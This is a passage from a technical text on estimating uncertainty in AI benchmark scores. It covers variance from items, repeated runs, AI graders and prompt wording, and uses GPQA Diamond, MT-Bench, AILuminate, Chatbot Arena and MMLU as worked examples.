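Estimating the two variance components separately takes at least two runs of each item. Let $\hat p_i$ be the share of the $r$ runs in which the model got item $i$ right. The estimate of $\sigma_w^2$ is the average of $\frac{r}{r-1}\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$. The estimate of $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the $\hat p_i$ minus $\sigma_w^2/r$. The subtraction is necessary because chance makes the $\hat p_i$ vary more than the model's true success rates on the items. Wang tested this correction on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, with five runs of each. Without it, the between-item component of a comparison between two models was wrong by about 70 percent, and adding more questions did not reduce the error.

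Evaluators often estimate run-to-run variation from the spread of a few whole-benchmark scores. Wang simulated 100 coin-flip questions with five runs and found that the variance estimated this way was about 500 times more variable than an estimate from the question-level results. That means a typical error in the standard deviation of roughly 36 percent, compared with less than 2 percent using the question-level results. Evaluators already have these results, so the better estimate requires no new data.

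Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the split on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They ran 16 models five times on each problem, with each of two prompts. For the median model, the within-item component was 0.34 times the between-item component. Borrowing that ratio for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond would be a Type B evaluation, and a weak one, since programming problems are not science questions. It does show how the two measurands respond to the design of the test:

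| Design | Within-item part (points) | Between-item part (points) | Standard uncertainty, benchmark accuracy | Standard uncertainty, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 198 items, 1 run | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 198 items, 5 runs | 0.4 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 198 items, unlimited runs | 0 | 1.7 | 0 | 1.7 |
| 792 items, 1 run | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Running four times as many items once would take 792 answers and halve the uncertainty in the estimate of generalized accuracy, while running the existing items five times would take 990 answers and barely reduce it.

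Zhou and colleagues express the limit as a ceiling, $1 + \sigma_w^2/\sigma_b^2$, the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance of a score. The median ceiling across models was 1.34, so unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by 14 percent, and the most variable model's by 23 percent. Repetition helped so little because about four-fifths of the problems had the same result in all five runs.

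The study also measured the effect of a common mistake, treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent answers. The resulting interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set of problems.

On other benchmarks, repeated runs may be able to remove much more of the variance. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), which tests agents that use a scientific simulator, one configuration of GPT-5.1 attempted 200 multiple-choice items four times and gave both right and wrong answers on 118 of them. Miller considered a hypothetical benchmark whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes $\sigma_b^2$ 1/12 and $\sigma_w^2$ 1/6. Two runs then remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number of runs can remove more than two-thirds. An evaluator has to measure the split between $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_w^2$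 on the benchmark being used, and Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough.

Whether to pay for more runs also depends on the price of a new item. If $c_\text{item}$ is the cost of adding an item and $c_\text{run}$ the cost of one more answer, Zhou and colleagues give the best number of runs as

$$r^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_\text{item}}{c_\text{run}}}$$

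On their data, repeated runs become worthwhile once an item costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer. Science questions that need an expert writer and expert checkers surely cost far more than that, which favours several runs per item, though the ceiling still applies.

Miller advises against setting the model's temperature to zero to eliminate run-to-run variation. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. In a true-or-false version of the hypothetical benchmark, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so the probability of a correct answer on each question becomes 0 or 1. The within-item component vanishes, but the between-item component triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for a single run stays the same, and more runs can no longer reduce it. Wang saw a similar shift in comparisons between real models on CRUXEval, a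 test of reasoning about code. Within-item variation dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and between-item variation at 0.2, with about the same total. Lowering the temperature also changes the measurand, because the score now describes the model at a different setting.

### Related items and differences between models

The formulas so far assume independent items. Many benchmarks break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, or by translating one question into several languages. The scores then rise and fall together, like the ten resistors calibrated against one standard, and the uncertainty is larger than the simple formula gives. Miller recommended clustered standard errors, which add a covariance term for every pair of items in the same group, or cluster. To calculate one, the evaluator subtracts the benchmark's mean score from each item's score and adds up the differences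 within each cluster. If $D_c$ is that sum for cluster $c$,

$$u_\text{clustered}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c D_c^2$$

Squaring each sum produces the covariance terms.

Miller applied this to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose from 0.46 to 0.51 points. The correction depends on how strongly the scores within a cluster agree, which can't be determined from the number of questions per passage.

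Correlation helps when the measurand is the difference between two models. If both answer the same items, a hard set of questions lowers both scores, and much of the effect cancels in the difference. The gauge block comparison benefits in the same way from having both blocks on one test bed. With $\rho$ as the correlation between the two models' item scores, Miller's formula for the paired difference is

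$$u^2(A-B) = u_A^2 + u_B^2 - 2\rho\,u_A u_B$$

This is the GUM's covariance formula with sensitivity coefficients of 1 and −1.

GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 differ by 4.0 points in CAISI's results. Treating the scores as independent gives the difference a standard uncertainty of 2.5 points, so it is not significant at the usual 5 percent level. But the uncertainty depends on how many missed questions the models have in common. GPT-5.5 missed 9 questions and GLM-5.2 missed 17. If all 9 were among the 17, the uncertainty would be 1.4 points, and the difference would be nearly three times its uncertainty. If the models missed entirely different questions, the uncertainty would be 2.6 points. Readers can't work out the overlap from the published percentages, but they could if a developer released the question-level results.

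Miller's example of how pairing reduces variance contains an arithmetic error. When two models have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference between their scores, but Miller says it falls by a third. The same error affects Miller's estimate of how many questions are needed to detect a 3-point difference four times out of five. For a benchmark with no run-to-run variation, Miller gives 969, but the correct number is 727. Another of Miller's examples has 198 questions, the same number as GPQA Diamond, with difficulty spread evenly. After the same correction, the smallest difference an evaluator could reliably detect in that example is 12.9 points with one run per question and 6.8 points with ten.

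Repeated runs therefore help more with comparisons than with single scores. Pairing removes much of the between-item variance but none of the within-item variance, because the random variation in one model's answers is independent of the other's. Wang compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that within-item variation in the score differences usually exceeded between-item variation. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimated that the scores of a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or repetition. Either technique alone lowers this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

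Adjacent models on a leaderboard may differ by less than that. Zhou and colleagues used paired comparisons and five runs, but could not distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent ranks were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

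### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues propose another way to estimate generalized accuracy, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM). This is a regression for outcomes such as right or wrong that treats some of its terms as random draws from a population. In a simple version for benchmark results, model $j$ has an ability $\theta_j$, item $i$ has a difficulty $\delta_i$, and the difference between them sets the log-odds of a correct answer:

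$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j - \delta_i, \qquad \delta_i \sim N(0,\,\sigma_\delta^2)$$

A difference of zero means an even chance of success, and a difference of 3 means a 95 percent chance. The regression treats the difficulties as random draws from a normal distribution and estimates its spread $\sigma_\delta$ from the data. Generalized accuracy is the average of $p_{ij}$ over that whole distribution, including difficulties that no benchmark item has.

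This average differs from the success rate on a typical item. If a model has an ability of 3 and the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, its chance of answering an item of medium difficulty correctly is 95 percent, but its generalized accuracy is 87 percent. Hard items lower its accuracy more than easy items raise it, because its chance of success on an easy item cannot exceed 100 percent.

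According to NIST, the GLMM and the ordinary method gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA Diamond. The intervals were widest for the simple average, which uses one result per question, narrower with several trials per question, and narrowest with the GLMM. The GLMM's extra precision comes from assuming the shape of the distribution of question difficulty, which leaves only its centre and spread to estimate. An ordinary average makes no assumption about how difficulty varies.

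If the assumptions are wrong, the narrower interval may be too narrow. The simple version above assumes that one scale of difficulty fits every model, and that answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known. The assumption of a normal distribution may also be wrong. Wang notes that every model fails on some questions, and greater ability would not help a model on a question with a wrong answer key. A normal distribution does not fit a cluster of such questions well. NIST limits its claim to GLMMs that fit the data well, and notes that the method provides some ways to check the fit.

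The method also estimates the difficulty of each question. Chemistry questions were the hardest for the 22 models. Questions that their writers had labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert level had nearly the same median difficulty, so the labels were a poor guide. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Questions with extreme estimated difficulties are natural candidates for checking.

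NIST also used GLMMs to split each task's variance into variance between questions and variance between repeated answers to the same question. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83 percent both on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. The models answered each table question more consistently from run to run than each fallacy question, but their success varied more between table questions. The two components add up to $\mu(1-\mu)$, so tasks with the same average have about the same total variance, and a task with more of one component has less of the other. Collecting more answers per question would therefore reduce uncertainty more for the fallacy questions than for the table questions.

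NIST describes GLMMs as uncommon among AI evaluators, but other researchers have begun to use them. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gives each prompt its own random term because the same prompt recurs under several test conditions. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares models on several questions about each of a set of research papers and gives each paper a random term, which is another way of handling clusters.

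### Items that nobody sampled at random

The between-item term $\sigma_b^2/n$ applies to a random sample of questions, which benchmark developers seldom draw. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Developers selected all the items by random sampling in only 7.0 percent of them, and at least some of the items in 17.1 percent. Only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper illustrates the harm that non-random selection can do with questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. These questions contain numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

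GPQA Diamond's developers selected questions partly by who could answer them, so it is not a random sample of science questions either. The most defensible population is the questions that similar experts would write and that would pass the same checks, which is much narrower than "graduate-level science". Even then, the score depends on the proportion of chemistry questions, since chemistry was harder for the models. The mix of subjects can change rankings too. Neuhof and Benjamini found in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* that the order of models on MMLU, a test covering many subjects, varied substantially by subject.

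An evaluator can respond by reporting benchmark accuracy alone, which needs no assumption about sampling, or by reporting both benchmark and generalized accuracy, as Zhou and colleagues did for the most recent LeetCode problems. They describe the wider population as an idealisation. The evaluator can also keep generalized accuracy as the measurand and add a Type B component for an unrepresentative sample. The evaluator would then have to estimate the size of that component, perhaps by recalculating the score for other plausible mixes of subjects.

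### Accuracy and capability

Even a perfect random sample of questions would only show how accurately a model answers that kind of question, but readers often take the score as evidence of something broader, such as scientific reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls a capability a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct.

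That support is often weak. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. If reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measured different things, the rankings from two reasoning benchmarks should be closer to each other than to those from a knowledge benchmark, but often they were not. One measure from BBQ, a test of social bias, produced rankings closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks.

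The usual reply is that an uncertainty budget covers error about a defined quantity, and that evaluators must argue separately for the quantity's relevance. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, Keller, Steed and Bergman list construct validity and uncertainty as separate open questions for the field. Similarly, the uncertainty budget for a gauge block covers its length at 20 °C, and the machinist decides whether that length suits a particular machine. This reply answers the objection about capability, as long as the evaluator attaches the error bar to "accuracy on questions like these" and not to "scientific reasoning". It answers the objection about sampling less well, because the budget itself assumes random sampling.

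Even when the measurand is well defined, other effects can matter more than the two components in this section. *The Metanym Game* (2026) describes a run of GPQA Diamond in which Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82 of 198 questions right. The formula for one run gives a score of 41 percent with a standard uncertainty of 3.5 points. But the evaluators had capped answers at 2,048 tokens (word fragments), and 103 responses contained no readable answer. When they raised the cap to 8,192 tokens and asked those questions again, only 13 responses were unreadable. The lower cap had kept the model from giving a readable answer to 90 questions, or 45 percent of the benchmark. Repeating the test under the same cap would not have shown how much this affected the score.

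## AILuminate and MT-Bench: uncertainty from AI graders, and generalizability theory

GPQA Diamond has an answer key, so marking adds little uncertainty to its scores. Many benchmarks have no key. AILuminate measures whether a model responds safely to hazardous requests, and MT-Bench measures how good a model's responses are to 80 two-part conversation questions. An AI grader usually makes these judgments, and a different grader might score the same response differently.

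*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compares 12 AI graders that each gave the same 977 Brazilian exam-practice essays a mark out of 1,000. The harshest and most lenient graders' marks differed by 219 points on average. Yet all 12 graders' marks correlated about equally well with human marks, so a developer who checked only the correlation would have missed the difference.

Educational testers faced this problem with human markers and addressed it with generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. Testers use it to estimate how much each source of variation contributes to a score, and then to predict the error of untried test designs.

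### A crossed study and a decision study

Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains the method with an invented writing test. The essay topics and the raters are its two facets, meaning the conditions of measurement that could have been different. In a crossed study, every person writes on every topic and every rater marks every essay. The score of person $p$ on topic $t$ from rater $r$ is then a sum:

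$$X_{ptr} = \mu + \nu_p + \nu_t + \nu_r + \nu_{pt} + \nu_{pr} + \nu_{tr} + \nu_{ptr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\nu_t$ is how easy the topic is for everyone, and $\nu_r$ is how lenient the rater is with everyone. The terms with two-letter subscripts are interactions. For example, $\nu_{pt}$ is large when someone does much better on one topic than their general ability and the topic's difficulty would predict. The last term is whatever is left over.

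Analysis of variance estimates the variance of each term by comparing averages taken in different ways. To find the person-by-topic component, for instance, the tester averages each essay's marks over the raters and measures the spread that remains after removing the separate effects of person and topic. Some of that spread is leftover noise, which the tester subtracts, much as the GPQA calculation subtracted chance variation from the spread between items.

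A decision study then projects the error of a new design by dividing each component by the number of conditions it is averaged over. With three topics and two raters, Brennan's numbers become:

| Source | Variance, one topic and one rater | Variance, three topics and two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between people | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Topic difficulty | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Rater leniency | 0.02 | 0.01 |
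| Person by topic | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Person by rater | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Topic by rater | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Leftover | 0.12 | 0.02 |

How much of this counts as error depends on how the score is used. To compare a person with a fixed pass mark, the tester adds every row except the first. The sum is the variance of the absolute error, 0.12, which gives a standard error of 0.35. To rank people who all had the same topics and raters, the tester can ignore topic difficulty and rater leniency, because they shift everyone equally. The remaining error, called relative error, has a variance of 0.09 and a standard error of 0.30.

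Brennan also calculates a generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in observed scores that reflects real differences between people once shared shifts have cancelled:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_\delta^2} = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.09} = 0.74$$

where $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the relative error variance. If the tester only cares about these three topics, the person-by-topic component stops being error and becomes part of what the test measures. The coefficient rises to 0.30/0.34, or 0.88, with no new data. The tester has simply chosen a narrower measurand, as an evaluator does when reporting benchmark accuracy instead of generalized accuracy.

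### The same ideas in the GUM's terms

Most of the vocabulary translates.

| Generalizability theory | Nearest equivalent in the GUM |
|---|---|
| Universe score, the average over all acceptable conditions | Measurand |
| Facet | Source of uncertainty |
| Variance component divided by the number of conditions | Square of one standard uncertainty in the budget |
| Absolute standard error | Combined standard uncertainty |
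| Crossed study | Type A evaluation of several components at once |
| No equivalent | Type B evaluation |
| Generalizability coefficient | No equivalent |

The score model is a plain sum, so every sensitivity coefficient is 1. JCGM remarks that someone who could vary every input could evaluate the uncertainty by statistics alone, and this describes a crossed study quite well.

Generalizability theory is limited by its lack of Type B evaluation, because it needs data for every source of uncertainty. A study with one grader has no spread between graders to analyse, so its results omit the grader component. Under the GUM, an evaluator in that position could take a figure from earlier studies and justify its use.

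A generalizability coefficient also differs from an uncertainty because it depends on how much the measured objects vary. An evaluator can raise it by adding some very weak models to the comparison, whereas the gauge block's uncertainty of 32 nm would stay the same whatever other blocks the laboratory owned. The coefficient measures how well a test separates a particular group of models, but it does not give the error in any model's score.

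### AILuminate with three graders

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, adapts the method to AI evaluation under the name total evaluation error. For AILuminate, Messing used 36 of the benchmark's prompts and four models' responses to them. Removing three refusals left 141 items, each a prompt with one response. Three AI graders judged every item as safe or unsafe, using five wordings of the grading instructions and three temperature settings, with eight repeats of each combination. This produced 50,760 gradings.

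Leaving out temperature, Messing's formula for the variance of the average score is

$$u^2 = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{n_w} + \frac{\sigma_{ij}^2}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma_{iw}^2}{n_i n_w} + \frac{\sigma_{wj}^2}{n_w n_j} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_j n_w n_r}$$

for $n_i$ items, $n_j$ graders, $n_w$ wordings and $n_r$ repeats. In the full design, the components contributed these shares:

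| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Choice of grader | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item by grader | 16.7% |
| Wording by grader | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

Some graders were stricter overall than others, and the graders also disagreed about which items were unsafe. About 94 percent of the judgements were "safe", so nearly all the disagreement concerned a small number of borderline responses.

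The wording of the grading instructions contributed less than 0.5 percent by itself, but the wording-by-grader interaction contributed 12.4 percent. A new wording changed the strictness of different graders by different amounts, and these changes mostly cancelled in the average. They would not cancel for an evaluator who uses a single grader, so the wording would still matter.

Messing used the components to compare 360 designs. The starting point was 141 items with one grader, one wording and no repeats. Using three graders and three wordings reduced the standard error by 49 percent for nine times the cost. The full design cost 120 times as much as the starting point and reduced the standard error by only another 5 percent. At the original cost, using fewer items and more graders gave a standard error 9 percent lower.

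An evaluator can find this out with far fewer than 50,000 gradings. Messing suggests a pilot of 540, with 30 items, three wordings, two graders and three repeats. In simulations, the projections were right about the most useful improvement 98 percent of the time, though a small pilot shows which component is largest more reliably than it shows that component's exact size.

### Why more data can make an interval worse

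Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Messing had three AI graders score both answers in 4,676 of these matches, using five wordings of the instructions. Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations of grader and wording as the true value, then drew random samples of matches, scored each sample with one combination, and calculated an ordinary 95 percent interval from the number of matches. The intervals contained the true value as often as they should with 100 matches, but only 79 percent of the time with 2,000.

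The ordinary interval is centred on the result of one grader with one wording, which differs from the average of all 15 by a fixed amount. With few matches the interval is wide enough to cover that offset. As matches accumulate, the interval shrinks around the wrong value. If the offsets are roughly normal with standard deviation $\tau$, and the ordinary standard uncertainty is $s/\sqrt{n}$, the coverage is

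$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{1 + n\tau^2/s^2}}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Coverage of 79 percent at 2,000 matches implies that $\tau$ is about 1.2 times the ordinary standard uncertainty at that point. The same formula then gives 94 percent at 100 matches, in line with the simulation, and 38 percent at 20,000.

Intervals that included the variance between graders and between wordings covered the true value at least 95 percent of the time at every sample size. The test used the panel's own average as the true value, so it can't detect errors that all three graders share. Averaging also raised agreement with the human votes on individual matches, excluding ties, from 67.0 percent with one grader to 74.9 percent.

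Developers can also exploit unreported grader variance. Meta tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena before a launch and published only the best result. The highest score among 27 equally good entries will exceed their average by about two standard deviations by chance. Messing estimated that this gain would be 56 points on the Arena's Elo scale (a chess rating system) if one AI grader with one prompt wording replaced the human voters. Averaging over three graders and five wordings reduced the gain to 32 points, below the 45 possible with human voting.

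### The limit on a single grader

Messing's analysis concerns the error in an average score. People more often use benchmarks to compare models. In a comparison, a grader's general strictness cancels out, like topic difficulty in the writing test, but its preference for particular models remains.

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from MT-Bench, which uses a scale from 1 to 10. With GPT-5.2 as the grader, GPT-5.2 scored 8.67 and the small model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 6.10. With Qwen as the grader, GPT-5.2 scored 7.91 and Qwen scored 8.02. Changing the grader turned GPT-5.2's 2.57-point lead into a 0.11-point deficit. Using more questions would only have made the estimate of each gap more precise.

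Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, uses about 350,000 judgements to work out what this implies for the size of a benchmark. The study covered 42 systems: 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. Nine graders each scored the responses three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The items came from MT-Bench, from two other collections of open-ended requests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and from a set that Anand had selected for separating models well.

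Anand treats the system $s$ as the object of measurement, with items $i$ and graders $j$ as facets. If all systems face the same items and graders, the terms $\nu_i$, $\nu_j$ and $\nu_{ij}$ are equal for every system and drop out of any comparison. Only the terms that involve the system remain:

$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{sj}^2}{n_j} + \frac{1}{n_i}\left(\sigma_{si}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{sij}^2}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_j n_r}\right)$$

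The number of items $n_i$ divides every term except $\sigma_{sj}^2/n_j$, the part due to graders favouring particular systems. With one grader and an unlimited number of items, the other three terms vanish and the error variance is simply $\sigma_{sj}^2$. The generalizability coefficient therefore approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

and no number of items can take it higher. As Anand points out, this follows from textbook algebra. The new part is the measurement of where the ceiling lies on benchmarks that people use.

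The answer depended heavily on which graders Anand counted. Anand included three of the nine to test the method: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a second copy of a model already on the panel, reached through a different provider. Anand treats the result from the other six, all current models, as the main one. The table also gives the number of graders needed to reach a coefficient of 0.8, a conventional threshold, with 30 items and three repeats.

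| Items | Ceiling, nine graders | Graders needed | Ceiling, six graders | Graders needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

With nine graders, a single grader does not reach the 0.8 threshold on any item set. With six, a single grader reaches it on every item set except MT-Bench, which falls just short and has a 95 percent interval of 0.68 to 0.87.

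The results above come from a general-purpose rubric. When Anand switched to MT-Bench's own instructions, which use a wider scale and supply reference answers for some questions, the ceiling on matched data rose from 0.623 to 0.798 and the number of graders needed fell from 18 to 3. The cost per grading did not increase.

### A decision study for MT-Bench

Anand's nine-grader results are enough to project the reliability of other designs. The published variance components for MT-Bench are 0.044 for differences between systems, 0.286 for system by item, and 0.267 for system by item by grader. The ceiling of 0.600 implies a system-by-grader component of 0.0293. Anand's coefficient of 0.463 for 30 items then implies a component of about 0.10 for variation between repeated gradings.

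For 80 items and three graders, the relative error variance is

$$\frac{0.286}{80} + \frac{0.0293}{3} + \frac{0.267}{240} + \frac{0.10}{240} = 0.0149$$

A difference between two systems has twice this variance, so its standard uncertainty is √0.0298, or 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.34 points, the smallest difference that would be significant at the 5 percent level. Other designs compare as follows:

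| Design | Gradings per system | Smallest significant difference (points) | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 items, one grader | 80 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 80 items, one grader, three repeats | 240 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 240 items, one grader | 240 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 80 items, three graders | 240 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Unlimited items, one grader | Unlimited | 0.47 | 0.60 |

Three of these designs use 240 gradings, but only the one with extra graders improves the comparison much. It is even better than having one grader score an unlimited number of items. The 0.34 is still a lenient standard, because a true difference of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time. A difference would have to be about 0.48 points to be detected four times out of five.

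Having the same grader repeat its judgments helps least. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two OpenAI models to choose between pairs of good answers, 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6 percent of a grader's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same question. A majority vote over repeats largely removes that noise, but the two graders still agreed on only 76 percent of the questions.

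Repeated requests also don't always produce new gradings. In Anand's study, 99.8 percent of the repeated gradings at first came back identical because the service relaying the requests had stored the earlier responses and returned copies. A Type A evaluation of those data would have found almost no variation between repeats.

### Asking which answer is better

Anand also tried a pairwise design, in which the grader picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each one. Four graders compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline model on 24 items, once with the system's answer first and once with the baseline's first. The graders agreed much more in these comparisons than when they scored answers. After averaging the two orders, the ceiling for a single grader was 0.986, with a 95 percent interval from 0.934 to 1.

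A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The advantage reached 25 points for one system and varied too much to be corrected by subtracting a constant. Running every comparison in both orders cancels it but doubles the number of comparisons. A study that used only one order would not have revealed the problem, because a grader that always favours the first answer is perfectly consistent. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the textbook cited for GPQA Diamond, also warns that reliability analysis does not detect this kind of systematic bias.

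One grader may be unable to separate similar models despite the high ceiling. The systems in this test won between 10 and 87 percent of their comparisons, and such a wide spread raises the coefficient. The system-by-grader variance was 0.0011, so even with unlimited items the smallest significant difference is $1.96\sqrt{2 \times 0.0011}$, or 9 percentage points. That figure is more useful than the 0.986 for choosing between two good models.

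### A random sample of graders or a fixed panel

All the projections so far divide the grader variance by the number of graders, which treats the graders as a random sample from a larger population. Zhu and colleagues instead treat theirs as a fixed pool. They argue that each grader's tendencies are lasting properties and that the benchmark score is the average over the pool. Their formula for the grader's contribution is

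$$\frac{\sigma_j^2}{n_j}\cdot\frac{N_j - n_j}{N_j - 1}$$

where $N_j$ is the size of the pool. When the evaluator uses the whole pool, the contribution is exactly zero.

The two readings give very different uncertainties for the same data. Zhu and colleagues had five graders mark GPT-5.2's answers on MT-Bench and found an average score of 8.72. Their variance components give these standard uncertainties:

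| Design for 80 questions | Gradings | Fixed pool of five graders | Five graders as a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, picked at random | 80 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Five graders taking turns | 80 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| All five on every question | 400 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Zhu and colleagues recommend having graders take turns. Each of the five graders marks 16 of the 80 questions, so the total cost is about the same as for one grader, and differences in strictness cancel within the pool. This design is a good choice whether the result is meant to apply to these five graders or to AI graders in general. But a score of 8.72 with a standard uncertainty of 0.10 applies only to these five, one of which is GPT-5.2 itself, and a claim about AI graders in general needs a standard uncertainty of at least 0.31.

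A fixed panel suits a leaderboard that uses the same named graders for every model, just as benchmark accuracy suits a fixed list of questions. But the panel is hard to keep fixed. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer grader versions, and severity changed in every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. The provider also withdrew one of the 12 graders during the study.

Treating graders as a random sample has a different weakness, because nobody draws them at random and they have much in common. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), 16 models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. Their ratings agreed more with each other than with those of trained observers. Combining the models' votes made the ratings a worse guide to how much the pupils learned.

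A crossed study can't detect an error that all its graders share, because it only measures differences between them. Suppose each grader's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two graders' errors have a correlation of $r$. The average of $n_j$ graders then has an error variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1 + (n_j - 1)\,r]}{n_j}$$

while the crossed study reports $\sigma^2(1-r)/n_j$. With three graders and a correlation of 0.5, the reported standard uncertainty is half the true one. This is the problem of the ten resistors calibrated against one standard, except that here the evaluator doesn't know the correlation. Estimating it takes some outside reference, such as human labels.

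When Anand averaged the nine graders in random teams of two or three, the system-by-grader variance fell almost exactly in proportion to team size, as the theory predicts. Random groupings of the same nine graders would give that result whatever their errors were, so the test does not show that the graders are independent. In Anand's more informative comparison of five open-weight models, graders from different model families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family, so a panel of five graders from one developer offers less variety than its size suggests.

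### Whether three graders are enough

Messing's treatment of the AILuminate graders mixes the two readings. In the formal model, the three graders are fixed and the target is their average. But the formula still includes variance from the choice of grader, as if other graders could have been used. If the target is the average of these three, that variance, 43.8 percent of the total, drops out, and the standard error is 25 percent smaller than Messing's.

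If the graders are a sample, Messing's standard error is too small. The formula divides the sum of the squared deviations by three, the number of graders, which is right for a complete population. Dividing by two, as is right for a sample, raises the standard error by about 10 percent. A standard deviation based on three values is also very uncertain. For normal data, its relative uncertainty is 52 percent, and a 95 percent interval for the true value runs from about half the estimate to six times it.

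The gauge block budget handled a similar problem by using degrees of freedom. Three graders give two degrees of freedom. With the AILuminate shares, the Welch–Satterthwaite formula then gives about six effective degrees of freedom for the total, which raises the coverage factor from 1.96 to 2.45. This and the corrected divisor make the 95 percent interval nearly 40 percent wider than Messing's. The interval for a random sample of graders is therefore almost twice as wide as the interval for a fixed panel, based on the same 50,760 gradings.

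Messing acknowledges that having few conditions is a problem. In the simulations, nominal 95 percent intervals based on as few as three conditions contained the true value only 80 to 90 percent of the time. Messing suggests a parametric bootstrap, which simulates many new data sets from the fitted model and uses the spread of the results. This corrects for having few graders if the model is right, but it adds no information about graders outside the panel.

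In a GUM-style budget, an evaluator with three graders could combine their spread with results from larger panels, such as Anand's nine or Sunkavalli's 12, and enter the grader component as a Type B evaluation. Those panels marked different material on different scales, so the figure would need a generous allowance for its own unreliability. The definition of the measurand should also state which graders are acceptable, alongside the list of items, because leaving out three graders that few people would choose raised Anand's ceiling for MT-Bench from 0.600 to 0.798.

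## MMLU: uncertainty from the wording of the prompt

MMLU is a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, on subjects from law to mathematics. It has an answer key, so no grader's opinion affects the score. The evaluator still has to write the text around each question, such as an instruction to reply with a single letter, and changing that text can change the score.

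Messing measured this effect as well as the effect of graders on AILuminate. Three models answered 200 MMLU questions under four wordings of the prompt and three temperature settings, with eight repeats of each combination, or 57,600 answers in all. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9 percent with one wording to 85.3 percent with another. The variance of the overall average had these sources:

| Source | Share of variance |
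|---|---|
| Differences between questions in the same category | 72.2% |
| Question by model | 10.5% |
| Differences between categories | 7.7% |
| Choice of models | 6.7% |
| Wording of the prompt, with its interactions | 2.7% |
| Everything else | 0.2% |

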